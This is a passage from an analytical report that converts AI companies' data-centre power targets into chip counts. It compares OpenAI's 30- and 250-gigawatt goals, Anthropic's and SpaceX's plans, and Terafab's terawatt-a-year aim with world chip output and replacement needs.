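The 26-gigawatt figure for all chips sold by the end of 2025 is therefore probably too low. Nvidia had sold about 4 million Hoppers outside China, with a combined TDP of 2.8 gigawatts. Multiplying that by 2.7 instead of 2 adds about 2 gigawatts to the total. The estimate of 31 gigawatts for chips sold in 2026 needs little correction, since few of them are Hoppers.

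### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.74 million H100e. That is 0.92 million H100e per gigawatt, which falls between the figures for the H100 and the GB200 in the table's IT columns, as expected, since OpenAI was renting both.

The table's figures can also reproduce the estimate. Epoch AI assumes about 1.48 Hoppers for every Blackwell in OpenAI's data centres. Per Blackwell, that makes 4.01 H100e of computing power drawing 4.24 kilowatts of IT power:

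$$\frac{1.48 \times 1 + 1 \times 2.53}{1.48 \times 1.45\ \text{kW} + 1 \times 2.09\ \text{kW}} \approx 0.95\ \text{H100e per kW}$$

At that rate, 1.9 gigawatts runs about 1.1 million chips, which equal 1.8 million H100e. The small difference from Epoch AI's figure comes partly from OpenAI's older A100s, which this calculation leaves out.

This checks the arithmetic but not the inputs, because Epoch AI's estimate uses the same server specifications. Epoch AI's other estimate, 1.64 million H100e, is better evidence because it is based on OpenAI's cloud spending and rental prices, not on watts. But its 90% interval, 1.14 to 2.41 million, is too wide to show whether the 1.9 gigawatts means IT or facility power. The interval includes both the 1.8 million H100e implied by IT power and the roughly 1.4 million implied by facility power.

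OpenAI's earlier figures show the same improvement as the table. They work out to about 0.5 million H100e per gigawatt at the end of 2023 and 0.64 million at the end of 2024. OpenAI had only 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, so rounding alone could change that year's ratio by a quarter or more.

### Huang's "4 million or 5 million GPUs"

In September 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a letter of intent with Nvidia for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, giving the number of chips only as "millions of GPUs". In a CNBC interview that day, Jensen Huang equated 10 gigawatts with "roughly, 4 million or 5 million GPUs", as quoted in TweakTown's *OpenAI and NVIDIA's new AI project requires 4-5 million GPUs*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Taps Nvidia in $100B Compute Pact* reports the same numbers. Nvidia's own blog describes the interview but doesn't repeat them (Salian, in *NVIDIA, OpenAI Announce 'the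 Biggest AI Infrastructure Deployment in History'*).

Huang's figure works out to 400,000 to 500,000 GPUs per gigawatt, or 2 to 2.5 kilowatts each. If he meant packages, that range fits the 450,000 to 480,000 Blackwells that one gigawatt of IT power would run. If the gigawatt has to power the whole site, the table gives 350,000 to 370,000 Blackwells, somewhat below his range.

He may instead have meant dies, as he did on his slide a month later. In that case, 10 gigawatts would run only 2 to 2.5 million packages, or 200,000 to 250,000 per gigawatt. That range happens to match the Rubin figure based on facility power, and the deal's first gigawatt was due to use Rubins.

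Huang's next remark suggests he was counting packages rather than dies. He said 4 or 5 million was about what Nvidia would ship that year, and Nvidia sold about 4.4 million packages in 2025, containing 7.7 million dies. The remark isn't conclusive, because he also said the number was twice the previous year's shipments, which is true of neither packages nor dies.

OpenAI's own figures suggest a similar ratio, about 400,000 chips per gigawatt. According to *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025), over 5 gigawatts of capacity under development would run over 2 million chips. Both numbers are minimums, so the ratio is approximate.

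### What a gigawatt and a chip can mean

Someone who hears "10 gigawatts of GB300s" could work out four different numbers of GPUs:

| 10 GW of GB300s | Packages | Dies |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power | 3.5 million | 6.9 million |
| IT power | 4.5 million | 9.0 million |

The largest figure is 2.6 times the smallest. Confusing dies with packages causes a larger error than confusing the two kinds of power, but it is easier to avoid because these chips have exactly two dies per package. Cooling overhead varies by site.

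Nvidia's product names can also cause miscounts, because a GB200 superchip contains two GPU packages. Epoch AI finds that people in the industry who mention "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 GPU packages.

### The conversion used for the targets

The rest of this report assumes that one gigawatt runs 400,000 chips with a combined 1 million H100e. A gigawatt means facility power unless a company specifies otherwise. Each chip has 2.5 H100e and needs 2.5 kilowatts in total, putting it between a TPUv7 and a GB200. Estimated sales for 2026 give almost the same result. Those 13 million chips would need 31 gigawatts, which is about 420,000 chips and 0.94 million H100e per gigawatt.

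One gigawatt can plausibly run 200,000 to 600,000 chips. The low end assumes a site full of Rubins, with enough power reserved to run them all at their maximum. The high end assumes a full gigawatt of IT power running only TPUv7s. A site with only Trainium2s would hold more, but little of the planned capacity will use a chip that old.

The computing power per gigawatt ranges from 0.8 to 2.5 million H100e. The lower chip counts usually go with the higher computing power, because a gigawatt runs fewer chips when each one is more powerful. The central value assumes chips like those on sale in 2026, so that a target can be compared with 2026 production. A data centre that opens in 2028 will probably use Rubins or their successors, so each gigawatt will run closer to 200,000 chips and provide 2 million H100e or more.

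## Which power targets have been set, and how firm are they?

OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. It wants 30 gigawatts by 2030, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated 250 gigawatts by 2033. SpaceX expects at least 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027, up from 1.7 in September 2026. According to one outside estimate, Anthropic's deals could take it past 30 gigawatts by the end of the decade. Terafab, a chip-making venture of SpaceX and Tesla, has the largest goal, to make a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of computing power every year.

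Some of these figures are much firmer than others. The firmest are for capacity that is already running. Buildings under construction will probably open, but may be late. A contract obliges someone to supply the capacity or pay for it, though often with conditions. A plan is only a company's stated intention, and an aspiration does not yet have a detailed plan.

| Capacity | Due | Date of the figure | Status |
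|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 1.9 GW | – | end of 2025 | running |
| SpaceX, 1.7 GW | – | September 2026 | running |
| SpaceX, 3.6 GW | during 2027 | November 2026 | under construction |
| OpenAI, 10 GW in the US | 2029 | January 2025 | contracted by April 2026 |
| Anthropic, up to 5 GW from Amazon | nearly 1 GW by end of 2026 | April 2026 | contracted |
| Anthropic, about 3.5 GW of TPUs | 2027–2031 | April 2026 | contracted |
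| SpaceX, 13 GW | end of 2027 | October 2026 | planned |
| OpenAI, 30 GW | 2030 | undated | planned |
| Anthropic, over 30 GW | end of the decade | September 2026 | outside estimate |
| OpenAI, 250 GW | 2033 | September 2025 | aspiration |
| Terafab, 1,000 GW a year | no date for the full rate | October 2026 | aspiration |

### OpenAI's 10 gigawatts of contracts

OpenAI announced its Stargate project in January 2025 as a $500 billion venture with Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. It committed to "securing" 10 gigawatts of AI infrastructure in the United States by 2029. On 29 April 2026, OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* that it had already passed that goal, having added more than 3 gigawatts in the previous 90 days.

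Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) shows that OpenAI had signed contracts for the capacity. Four months earlier, the company had 1.9 gigawatts running worldwide, less than a fifth of the contracted amount. Two of the three newest gigawatts came from a deal with Amazon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*.

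Much of the rest depends on data centres that Oracle has yet to finish. OpenAI's contracts with Oracle total 6 gigawatts, most of which was still in development in September 2026, according to 鲍 and 张's article *OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

Even a forecast made three months ahead can be hard to compare with the outcome. *Sam Altman Wants 250 Gigawatts of Power. Is That Possible?* (Gardizy, 2025), a newsletter from The Information, reported that in September 2025 OpenAI expected to end the year with about 2.4 gigawatts. The company later disclosed 1.9 gigawatts, about a fifth less. That may have been a real shortfall. But 2.4 is about 1.26 times 1.9, close to the usual ratio of facility power to IT power, so the forecast could be the facility power and the disclosed figure the IT power of the same data centres.

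OpenAI also has deals for chips, including the letter of intent with Nvidia for 10 gigawatts and a deal with AMD for 6 gigawatts. Adding these to the data-centre contracts would count much of the capacity twice, because the chips go into those buildings. The same is true of the 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeno, OpenAI's first custom chip, that Broadcom plans to deploy in its 2027 fiscal year.

### From 10 gigawatts to 30, and to 250

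The 30-gigawatt target for 2030 comes from a graphic that OpenAI published. Converge Digest, a trade news site, reports that the graphic also gave OpenAI's past capacity, about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 1.9 in 2025, and describes the growth as roughly threefold a year. Reaching 30 gigawatts by the end of 2030 would require much slower growth than that:

$$\left(\frac{30}{1.9}\right)^{1/5} \approx 1.74$$

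Reaching the target requires growth of 74% a year. If capacity tripled each year, OpenAI would pass 30 gigawatts in the middle of 2028. If it ends 2026 with 5 to 6 gigawatts, as some outside forecasts suggest, it would then need to grow by only 50 to 57% a year. The target therefore requires slower growth than OpenAI has recently achieved, although each percentage point now means far more construction.

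Oracle is building some of the capacity for this target at a site for OpenAI in New Mexico. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the site will hold about 5.1 million H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2028, nearly three times the computing power OpenAI used in total at the end of 2025. If Rubin chips filled the site, it would need about 2.7 gigawatts.

Two larger projects will not be complete by 2030. In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a campus in Ohio with at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The first 800 megawatts should open in 2028, and construction will run through 2032. Nvidia has financially backed the first 4.25 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, so that part is firmer than the rest.

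The other project is in Georgia, where OpenAI signed an agreement with the utility Georgia Power in July for 3.2 gigawatts of electricity. According to 李, in *云支出目标狂飙至7500亿美元*, also on Wallstreetcn, the first few hundred megawatts are due in 2028 and construction will also continue until 2032. OpenAI had a contract for the power but was still looking for partners to develop the site.

If neither project was part of April's total, OpenAI now has more than 23 gigawatts under some form of contract. How much of that will be running by the end of 2030 depends largely on how early the Ohio campus reaches full capacity.

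The 250-gigawatt figure is much less firm. Gardizy reported on 29 September 2025 that Altman had raised it inside OpenAI as a total for 2033, and called it "aspirational". It would be about a third of peak US electricity demand. At the $50 billion that a one-gigawatt site then cost, it would cost $12.5 trillion. In a Bloomberg opinion column, *Altman's AI Power Grab Is Tone Deaf and Infeasible*, Denning (2025) treats it as a target that Altman gave employees.

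OpenAI's public commitments are far below 250 gigawatts. Growing from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2030 to 250 at the end of 2033 would mean doubling every year for three years, while reaching 30 gigawatts requires growth of only 74% a year. The final doubling alone would add about 125 gigawatts.

### Revisions in both directions

OpenAI has dropped some projects while signing others. By the spring of 2026, it had paused a British project because of high energy costs and given up a site in Norway, and a planned expansion of its Texas campus had fallen through. By July, according to 李, OpenAI had left both the British and Norwegian projects and described the Texas expansion as paused. OpenAI still met its 10-gigawatt goal, which covered only the United States and didn't depend on any particular site.

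OpenAI's spending plans have gone down and then partly back up. In November 2025, Altman put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Early in 2026, OpenAI told investors it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030. By July it had raised that figure to $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026).

The first change was smaller than it looks because the two figures cover different periods. The $1.4 trillion covers eight years from late 2025, to 2033, while the $600 billion runs only to 2030. Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion is $175 billion a year, or about $900 billion by the end of 2030. On that basis, the cut to $600 billion was still substantial, but closer to a third than to the 57% that the headline figures suggest. OpenAI's spending would presumably be highest after 2030, which would make the cut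 smaller still.

A change in planned spending also doesn't translate directly into a change in gigawatts. OpenAI rents most of its capacity and pays over many years, so some of the cost of a data centre that opens in 2029 falls after 2030. Prices per gigawatt can change too. The $750 billion plan shows that in July OpenAI wanted more computing power than it had budgeted for a few months earlier, but not how much more.

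### Anthropic

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it had secured up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon, with nearly 1 gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 chips due by the end of 2026. The 5 gigawatts is a maximum, so Anthropic may receive less. *Meet the father of Claude*, an investor briefing from inter.capital, reports that Anthropic also agreed to a deal with Google and Broadcom that month for about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs from 2027 to 2031.

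Those two deals add up to 8.5 gigawatts, slightly more than the 7 to 8 gigawatts that earlier accounts attributed to Anthropic. In the newest estimate, from September, the investment research firm 22V Research (2026) pieced together the company's agreements and projected growth from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to over 30 by the end of the decade, though it warned that the timing could be imprecise.

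Most of the increase since April seems to come from Broadcom, which indicated on its September call with investors that Anthropic would need 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 gigawatts in 2028. If these are yearly additions, they total 15 gigawatts, more than four times April's TPU deal. If the 2028 figure includes the 2027 one, the total is 10 gigawatts. Either way, the 30-gigawatt figure is an analyst's sum of deals and announcements, and is less firm than a target set by Anthropic itself.

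Anthropic's documents for its planned stock-market listing give a better idea of what it has signed, though in dollars. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) took a total of $542 billion to $567 billion from the filing of 26 October. After an amendment on 10 November, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) explains that the filing contains several overlapping measures of commitments, and that published totals differ because they include different ones, so Anthropic did not necessarily sign $330 billion of new deals in those two weeks.

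Of the $900.9 billion, $451.6 billion falls before the end of 2030. The rest falls later because some power and data-centre agreements last 20 years.

The filing also shows why a contract for a gigawatt of capacity may not yet involve any chips. Anthropic's stated strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". At the end of June, it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started and that begin between 2026 and 2028. It typically buys computing power 12 to 18 months before that power becomes available. A contract for a building that opens in 2029 may therefore give little indication of which chips will fill it or whether a factory has the capacity to make them.

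Some of the contracts can also end early. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, a financial newsletter, counted $213.8 billion of arrangements that depended on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or that one side could terminate. Only $4.3 billion of that was due by September 2027, so these conditions matter mainly for the capacity planned after that.

Even a contract for hardware that is already running may not be firm. Anthropic's agreements to rent chips from SpaceX are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but either side can end them on 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for the first agreement and from March for the second.

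### SpaceX

SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised its computing targets in October 2026. In August it had told investors that it expected to end the year with over 2 gigawatts of computing capacity (SpaceX, 2026). Its chief executive, Musk, added that capacity should be closer to 10 gigawatts than 5 by the end of 2027, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*.

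On the same August call, he gave a "tentative target" of 20 gigawatts of power and cooling by the end of 2027, but thought the company would probably get close to 15, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026). This target is separate from the 10 gigawatts of computing, because power and cooling can be ready before any chips arrive. Fifteen gigawatts of facility power would run about 11.5 gigawatts of servers.

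The October call brought higher figures, which Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, listed along with how confident Musk was in each:

| Date | Computing capacity | How Musk or SpaceX described it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2026 | 1.7 GW | reported result |
| End of 2026 | 2.5–3 GW | "roughly 3 gigawatts" |
| During 2027 | 10 GW more | "highly confident" |
| End of 2027 | 13 GW | "surprised" if less |
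| End of 2027 | over 20 GW | "a small possibility" |

SpaceX defines its capacity as the number of installed GPUs times the power that each GPU and its share of the server draw. This measures IT power, which excludes cooling and electrical losses. At the ratio of 1.3 used for other sites, 13 gigawatts of IT power would need about 17 gigawatts of facility power. Comparing SpaceX's figure with another company's facility power would understate SpaceX's capacity by almost a quarter.

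The company added 0.3 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2026. To add 10 gigawatts in 2027, it would have to average 2.5 a quarter, about eight times as much. In October it told investors that it was bringing roughly 200,000 GB300s online each month, which is already much faster than its third-quarter pace. If it switched to Rubins, as it plans to, and installed the same number each month, it would add about 8 gigawatts in a year, because each Rubin draws more power. It would then need to install only modestly more chips to reach the target, provided that the pace it reported in October is accurate and that Nvidia can supply the Rubins.

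There is physical evidence for part of the plan. In the SemiAnalysis report *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) counted 3.6 gigawatts under construction in November and had identified sites for more than 9. They think 13 gigawatts is possible, though they note that it would be the most data-centre capacity any company has built in so short a time, about as much as Google has built since 1999. If the 9 gigawatts are all additional to the roughly 3 expected by the end of 2026, the sites they have found total about 12.

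SpaceX's target overlaps with Anthropic's because Anthropic rents some of the same chips. CoreWeave's goal of more than 8 gigawatts by 2030 also overlaps with other firms' targets, because those firms rent its capacity. Adding developers' targets to those of the companies they rent from counts some capacity twice, so the total is well above what all these companies together plan to build.

### Terafab's target is a yearly flow

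Most of the figures above are totals to be reached by some date, but Terafab's is an annual production rate. Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026) describes a project to produce 1 terawatt of computing power a year for AI and robotics. Musk called the schedule "very aggressive" and put "big error bars" on its target of starting volume production in the third quarter of 2028. He has not given a date for reaching the full terawatt.

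If Terafab reached that rate and its chips lasted five years, about 5 terawatts of them would eventually be in use at once, 20 times OpenAI's 250 gigawatts. US peak demand is about 750 gigawatts, so the chips made in one year, at about 1 terawatt, would need more power than the whole country uses at its peak. Some of the chips are for robots, which would draw their power outside data centres.

### Forecasts of world demand

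While a company's target is the power one buyer hopes to have, two independent forecasts from 2025 estimate how much all buyers together will use in 2030.

The International Energy Agency, in *Energy and AI* (2025), projected that the world's data centres would consume about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly double their 2024 use. That covers every kind of data centre, including those with no AI chips. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average draw:

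$$\frac{945{,}000\ \text{GWh}}{8{,}760\ \text{h}} \approx 108\ \text{GW}$$

Data centres need more capacity than they draw on average. Epoch AI says large AI sites use 60 to 80% of their capacity. If that range applies to data centres generally, an average draw of 108 gigawatts implies 135 to 180 gigawatts of capacity.

In *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (2025), Pilz, Mahmood and Heim of the think tank RAND got a much higher number for AI alone by extrapolating the growth in chip supply, which gave 68 gigawatts by 2027 and 327 by 2030. They assumed that exponential growth would continue and that electricity wouldn't stop it, so the 2030 figure is better read as what the chips would need than as what the grid will deliver.

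So far chip sales have been closer to RAND's path. The AI chips sold by November 2026 need a little over 50 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, including about 31 gigawatts for those sold during 2026. Even if sales stayed at 31 gigawatts a year, AI chips would need about 175 gigawatts by the end of 2030, before subtracting retired chips. That is near the top of the range implied by the IEA's projection for all data centres, so the agency's 2025 projection now looks low unless chip sales fall or many chips sit idle.

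OpenAI's 30 gigawatts and the 30 that 22V Research estimates for Anthropic would together be just under a fifth of RAND's world total for 2030, and between a third and a half of the capacity implied by the IEA's projection. Altman's 250 gigawatts, for OpenAI alone in 2033, is more than all the capacity implied by the IEA's projection for 2030.

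## How large is the gap between the targets and today's production?

OpenAI's target of 30 gigawatts by 2030 would take about 12 million AI chips, nearly as many as the world will make in 2026. Altman's target of 250 gigawatts would take about 100 million chips, or eight years of output at the 2026 rate. Terafab's target of a terawatt a year would take about 30 times the world's current annual chip output. No buyer gets every chip, so OpenAI would wait far longer than eight years for 250 gigawatts unless output keeps growing fast.

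### The chips each target implies

At 400,000 chips per gigawatt, the sum for Altman's figure is:

$$250\ \text{GW} \times 400{,}000 = 100\ \text{million chips}$$

Designers had sold about 33 million AI chips by the end of November 2026 and will sell about 13 million this year. Reaching 250 gigawatts would take three times as many chips as designers have ever sold, or 7.7 years of output at this year's rate.

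Each cell below gives a low, central and high value. The chip counts are based on assumed values of 200,000, 400,000 and 600,000 chips per gigawatt. The last column instead divides the target in gigawatts by the 31 gigawatts (range 26 to 38) of data-centre capacity that 2026's chips need.

| Target | Chips needed (millions) | Multiple of all chips sold so far | Years of 2026 output, in chips | Years of 2026 output, in gigawatts |
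|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 GW by 2030 | 6 / 12 / 18 | 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.9 / 1.4 | 0.8 / 1.0 / 1.2 |
| 250 GW by 2033 | 50 / 100 / 150 | 1.5 / 3 / 4.5 | 3.8 / 7.7 / 12 | 6.6 / 8.1 / 9.6 |
| 1,000 GW every year | 200 / 400 / 600 a year | 6 / 12 / 18 | 15 / 31 / 46 | 26 / 32 / 38 |

The gigawatt column measures the gap better than the chip counts do. The low chip counts are for sites that use only Rubins, and a Rubin draws nearly twice as much power as the average chip sold in 2026. Dividing 50 million Rubins by 13 million average chips therefore makes the gap look about half its real size.

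The comparison with the stock has the same problem. All the chips sold so far need a little over 50 gigawatts, so 250 gigawatts is nearly five times the power the stock needs, but it would run only three times as many chips, because many of the older chips are small TPUs and A100s that draw little power.

Two assumptions could change these results. Epoch AI has also used a multiplier of 2.5, instead of 2, to convert chip power to facility power. With that multiplier, 2026's chips would need 38 gigawatts, and 250 gigawatts would be 6.5 years of output. The number of years would rise if the targets refer to IT power, because the facilities would then need about 1.3 times as much power as the targets state. With the multiplier of 2, OpenAI's 30 gigawatts would then be 1.3 years of output, and 250 gigawatts would be 10.5.

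Output also rose during 2026. At the last quarter's rate of about 42 gigawatts a year, making the chips for 30 gigawatts would take a little under nine months, and making enough for 250 gigawatts would take six years.

OpenAI executives have mentioned even larger numbers. In July 2025 Altman joked about getting from 1 million GPUs to 100 million, which would need about 250 gigawatts. Greg Brockman, the company's president, has talked of a GPU for every person, or about 10 billion. Making that many would take more than 750 years at the 2026 rate, and running them would take several times as much electricity as the world uses.

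### Growth in gigawatts is slower than growth in computing power

Whether these gaps can close depends on how fast output grows, and the answer looks quite different depending on the unit.

| World output | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 7.8 million | 9.5 million | 13 million | 1.3-fold |
| Data-centre power needed | 8 GW | 15 GW | 31 GW | 2.0-fold |
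| Computing power | 5.3 million H100e | 13.5 million | 29 million | 2.3-fold |

Over two years, the computing power sold, measured in H100e, grew 5.5-fold, while the electrical power needed to run it grew 3.9-fold. Measuring progress towards a gigawatt target in H100e would therefore have overstated it by about 40%. The error compounds, so extrapolating to 2030 at the H100e growth rate gives about twice as much output as extrapolating at the gigawatt rate.

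Most of the difference arose in 2025, when Nvidia's buyers switched from Hoppers to Blackwells. In Epoch AI's quarterly sales table, the number of chips rose 1.3-fold from the first nine months of 2024 to the same months of 2025, while their power rose 2.0-fold and their computing power 2.8-fold. (The table omits the power of Amazon's older chips in 2024 and predates the correction to the Trainium2 count, but neither affects the comparison much.) In 2026, with no comparable switch until late in the year, the two measures grew at almost the same rate.

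Computing power and gigawatts sold will probably grow at different rates again in 2027. A gigawatt of Rubins has about 2.1 times the computing power of a gigawatt of GB300s. If Nvidia's customers switched completely from GB300s to Rubins and its output in gigawatts doubled, the computing power it sold would rise more than fourfold. AI developers would benefit from that increase, but only the doubling in gigawatts would count toward a target of 250 gigawatts.

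### What a single buyer can get

OpenAI had about 11% of the world's running AI computing power at the end of 2025. If it grows from 1.9 gigawatts to 5 or 6 during 2026, as some outside forecasts suggest, it will take 10 to 17% of the year's output of AI chips. The low end applies if OpenAI's gigawatts refer to facility power, and the high end if they refer to IT power.

If output stayed at 31 gigawatts a year, a buyer taking half of it would need 16 years to buy 250 gigawatts of chips. A buyer taking a quarter would need 32 years, and one taking a tenth would need 81.

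Output won't stay flat, so the more useful calculation is how fast it would have to grow. Suppose that OpenAI has 5 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and then buys a constant share *s* of world output, which grows by a factor *g* each year. It reaches a target of *T* gigawatts after *n* years if

$$s \times 31 \times \left(g + g^2 + \dots + g^n\right) = T - 5$$

The end of 2030 is four years away, and the end of 2033 is seven. Solving for *g* gives the growth rates below. The fourth column assumes that every chip stops working after four years, so only chips bought from 2030 onwards count towards the 2033 total.

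| Share of world output | Growth needed for 30 GW by 2030 | Growth needed for 250 GW by 2033 | The same, if chips last four years | World output in 2033, without retirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% a year | 64% a year | 68% a year | 990 GW |
| 25% | none | 39% a year | 44% a year | 300 GW |
| 50% | none | 20% a year | 28% a year | 115 GW |

Chip production looks well able to meet OpenAI's 30-gigawatt target. Even if output stayed at today's level, OpenAI could reach the target with a fifth of it. If OpenAI kept its present share, output would need to grow by at most 30% a year.

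For 250 gigawatts, the required growth is also slower than the recent doubling, even for a buyer that gets only 10% of the chips. But sustaining it would be extraordinary, because growth of 64% a year for seven years multiplies output by 32, to almost a terawatt a year in 2033. So if OpenAI's share stays near 10%, its 250 gigawatts would require the world to make about as many chips as Terafab's terawatt would.

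A larger share of world output would make the target much easier to reach, and OpenAI may well get one for a while. According to Epoch AI, the company's internal forecast is for "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, OpenAI would have to add 6 or 7 that year. That is about a tenth of world output if output doubles again in 2027, and about a fifth if it doesn't grow.

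But other buyers are trying to do the same thing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Both rates are well above the growth rate of chip output in gigawatts. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom and its financial partners plan to supply OpenAI and Anthropic with more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028, which is nearly a third of two years' output at the 2026 rate.

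Companies can't all raise their shares at once. Epoch AI gives an example in which the two leading developers start with 20% of the world's computing power and grow a third faster than the world total. Within five years they have about 80%, and after that they can't grow much faster than world production. If OpenAI alone took half of the supply until 2033, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX, every Chinese company and every smaller user would have to share the other half. A quarter seems a more sensible upper limit for a seven-year plan.

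OpenAI competes with several hyperscalers for chips, but it also rents computing power from them, so the chips they buy may still run its models. It can rent only what those companies don't want to keep for themselves or rent to others.

#### How the required growth compares with a forecast

TechInsights' *Datacenter AI Accelerators Q3 2025* (January 2026) forecast that the market for AI processors would grow from $220 billion in 2025 to more than $800 billion in 2030, or about 30% a year. Since the power used per dollar of AI chips has stayed roughly flat, output in gigawatts would grow at about the same rate.

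OpenAI needs chip production to grow by 30% to reach 30 gigawatts with a 10% share of the chips. If that growth continued until 2033, the world would make chips for about 710 gigawatts over the seven years, and OpenAI would need 35% of them to reach 250 gigawatts.

The forecast already looks too low, though. Growth of 30% would have put the whole market at about $285 billion in 2026, but Nvidia's compute revenue alone is on course for about $294 billion. TechInsights had just changed the year it expected the market to pass $500 billion from 2029 to 2028.

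#### The terawatt a year

Terafab has no date for reaching its full rate, so the required growth depends on the date assumed. World output would reach 1,000 gigawatts a year in 2031 if it kept doubling every year, in 2033 if it grew 64% a year, and around 2040 if it grew 30% a year.

Those dates are for all the world's factories combined. Terafab aims to reach that rate alone, and it has not yet made chips in volume. It would have to build about 32 times the capacity that now supplies Nvidia, Google, Amazon and everyone else, so the past growth of established manufacturers is weak evidence about its chances.

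### Replacing the chips that wear out

A company that reaches its target must keep buying chips to stay there. If a fleet has *S* gigawatts of chips and each lasts *L* years, a fraction 1/*L* of them reaches the end of its life in an average year. The company then has to buy

$$\frac{S}{L}\ \text{gigawatts of chips a year}$$

For a fleet of 250 gigawatts:

| Chip life | Replacement needed per year | Chips per year, at 400,000 per GW | Compared with all 2026 output |
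|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 125 GW | 50 million | 4.0 times |
| 4 years | 62.5 GW | 25 million | 2.0 times |
| 6 years | 42 GW | 17 million | 1.3 times |

Keeping 250 gigawatts running would take more new chips each year than the world is making in 2026, even if chips last six years. A 30-gigawatt fleet with a four-year chip life would need 7.5 gigawatts of new chips a year, about a quarter of 2026 output.

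Replacement matters much less while a fleet is growing. The chips that wear out this year are the ones the company bought *L* years ago, when it was buying fewer. If purchases grow by a factor *g* each year, retirements are 1/*g*<sup>*L*</sup> of current purchases. At 64% growth and a four-year life, retirements are about 14% of purchases. At 20% growth they are almost half, so retirements raise the required growth most for the buyer with a 50% share.

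After a company stopped growing, it would still have to replace old chips, and the amount would vary from year to year. A company that had reached 250 gigawatts by buying 64% more each year would have bought about 100 gigawatts of its chips in 2033. If those chips lasted four years, it would have to replace all 100 gigawatts in 2037, well above the average of 62.5 gigawatts a year.

### Would 250 gigawatts need 30 million GPUs a year?

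Alistair Alexander, writing for the news site Truthdig, estimated that 250 gigawatts could support 60 million GB300s and that OpenAI would have to order 30 million replacements a year to keep its data centres running. The annual figure spread widely through Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's colossal AI data center targets would consume as much electricity*, which put it in the headline.

The calculation has two inputs, the power each GPU needs and how long it lasts:

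$$\frac{250\ \text{GW}}{60\ \text{million}} \approx 4.2\ \text{kW per GPU} \qquad\qquad \frac{60\ \text{million}}{2\ \text{years}} = 30\ \text{million a year}$$

The first input, 4.2 kilowatts of facility power per GB300, is too high. Epoch AI's server data give 2.2 kilowatts per GB300 before cooling and losses. Large AI sites have an overhead of about 30%, which brings the total to about 2.9 kilowatts, while reaching 4.2 kilowatts would require an overhead of nearly 90%. At the lower figure, 250 gigawatts would run about 87 million GB300s, not 60 million.

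Tom's Hardware doesn't explain where the 60 million came from. Allowing each GPU three times its rated 1.4 kilowatts would give that number. Alexander may instead have been counting two-GPU superchips. A GB300 superchip accounts for about 3.9 kilowatts of server power, so 250 gigawatts would run 64 million of them. Those would contain about 130 million GPUs, so the headline would understate the number of GPUs by about half.

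The second input, a life of two years, is too short. Alexander attributed it to GPUs running day and night. Tom's Hardware objected that two years is a GPU's economic life, after which newer models make it less valuable, not the time it takes to break. But two years is short even for an economic life. Epoch AI gives a range of three to six years, and leading chips have stayed in frontier training for a median of 3.9 years.

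A two-year replacement cycle would also be hard to reconcile with the shortage that the headline implies. Owners scrap working chips early when electricity is scarce and better chips are easy to get. Replacing GB300s with Rubins, for example, roughly doubles a site's computing power without using more electricity. When chips are scarce, as in early 2026, owners have a reason to keep the old ones. If OpenAI wanted four times the world's 2026 output every year just for replacements, it would create that scarcity.

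Correcting both inputs gives the following:

| Life | GB300s needed per year to maintain 250 GW |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 43 million |
| 3 years | 29 million |
| 4 years | 22 million |
| 6 years | 14 million |

The published figure of 30 million is therefore plausible, but only because the two errors partly cancel. It corresponds to a chip lifespan of about three years, the short end of Epoch AI's range. About 22 million would be a better central estimate.

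Counting in GB300s is a little odd for a fleet that would exist in 2033, because Nvidia will have replaced the design several times by then. If OpenAI filled the sites with Rubins, 250 gigawatts would need about 53 million GPUs. If each GPU lasted four years, OpenAI would have to replace about 13 million a year, which would still be 62.5 gigawatts' worth.

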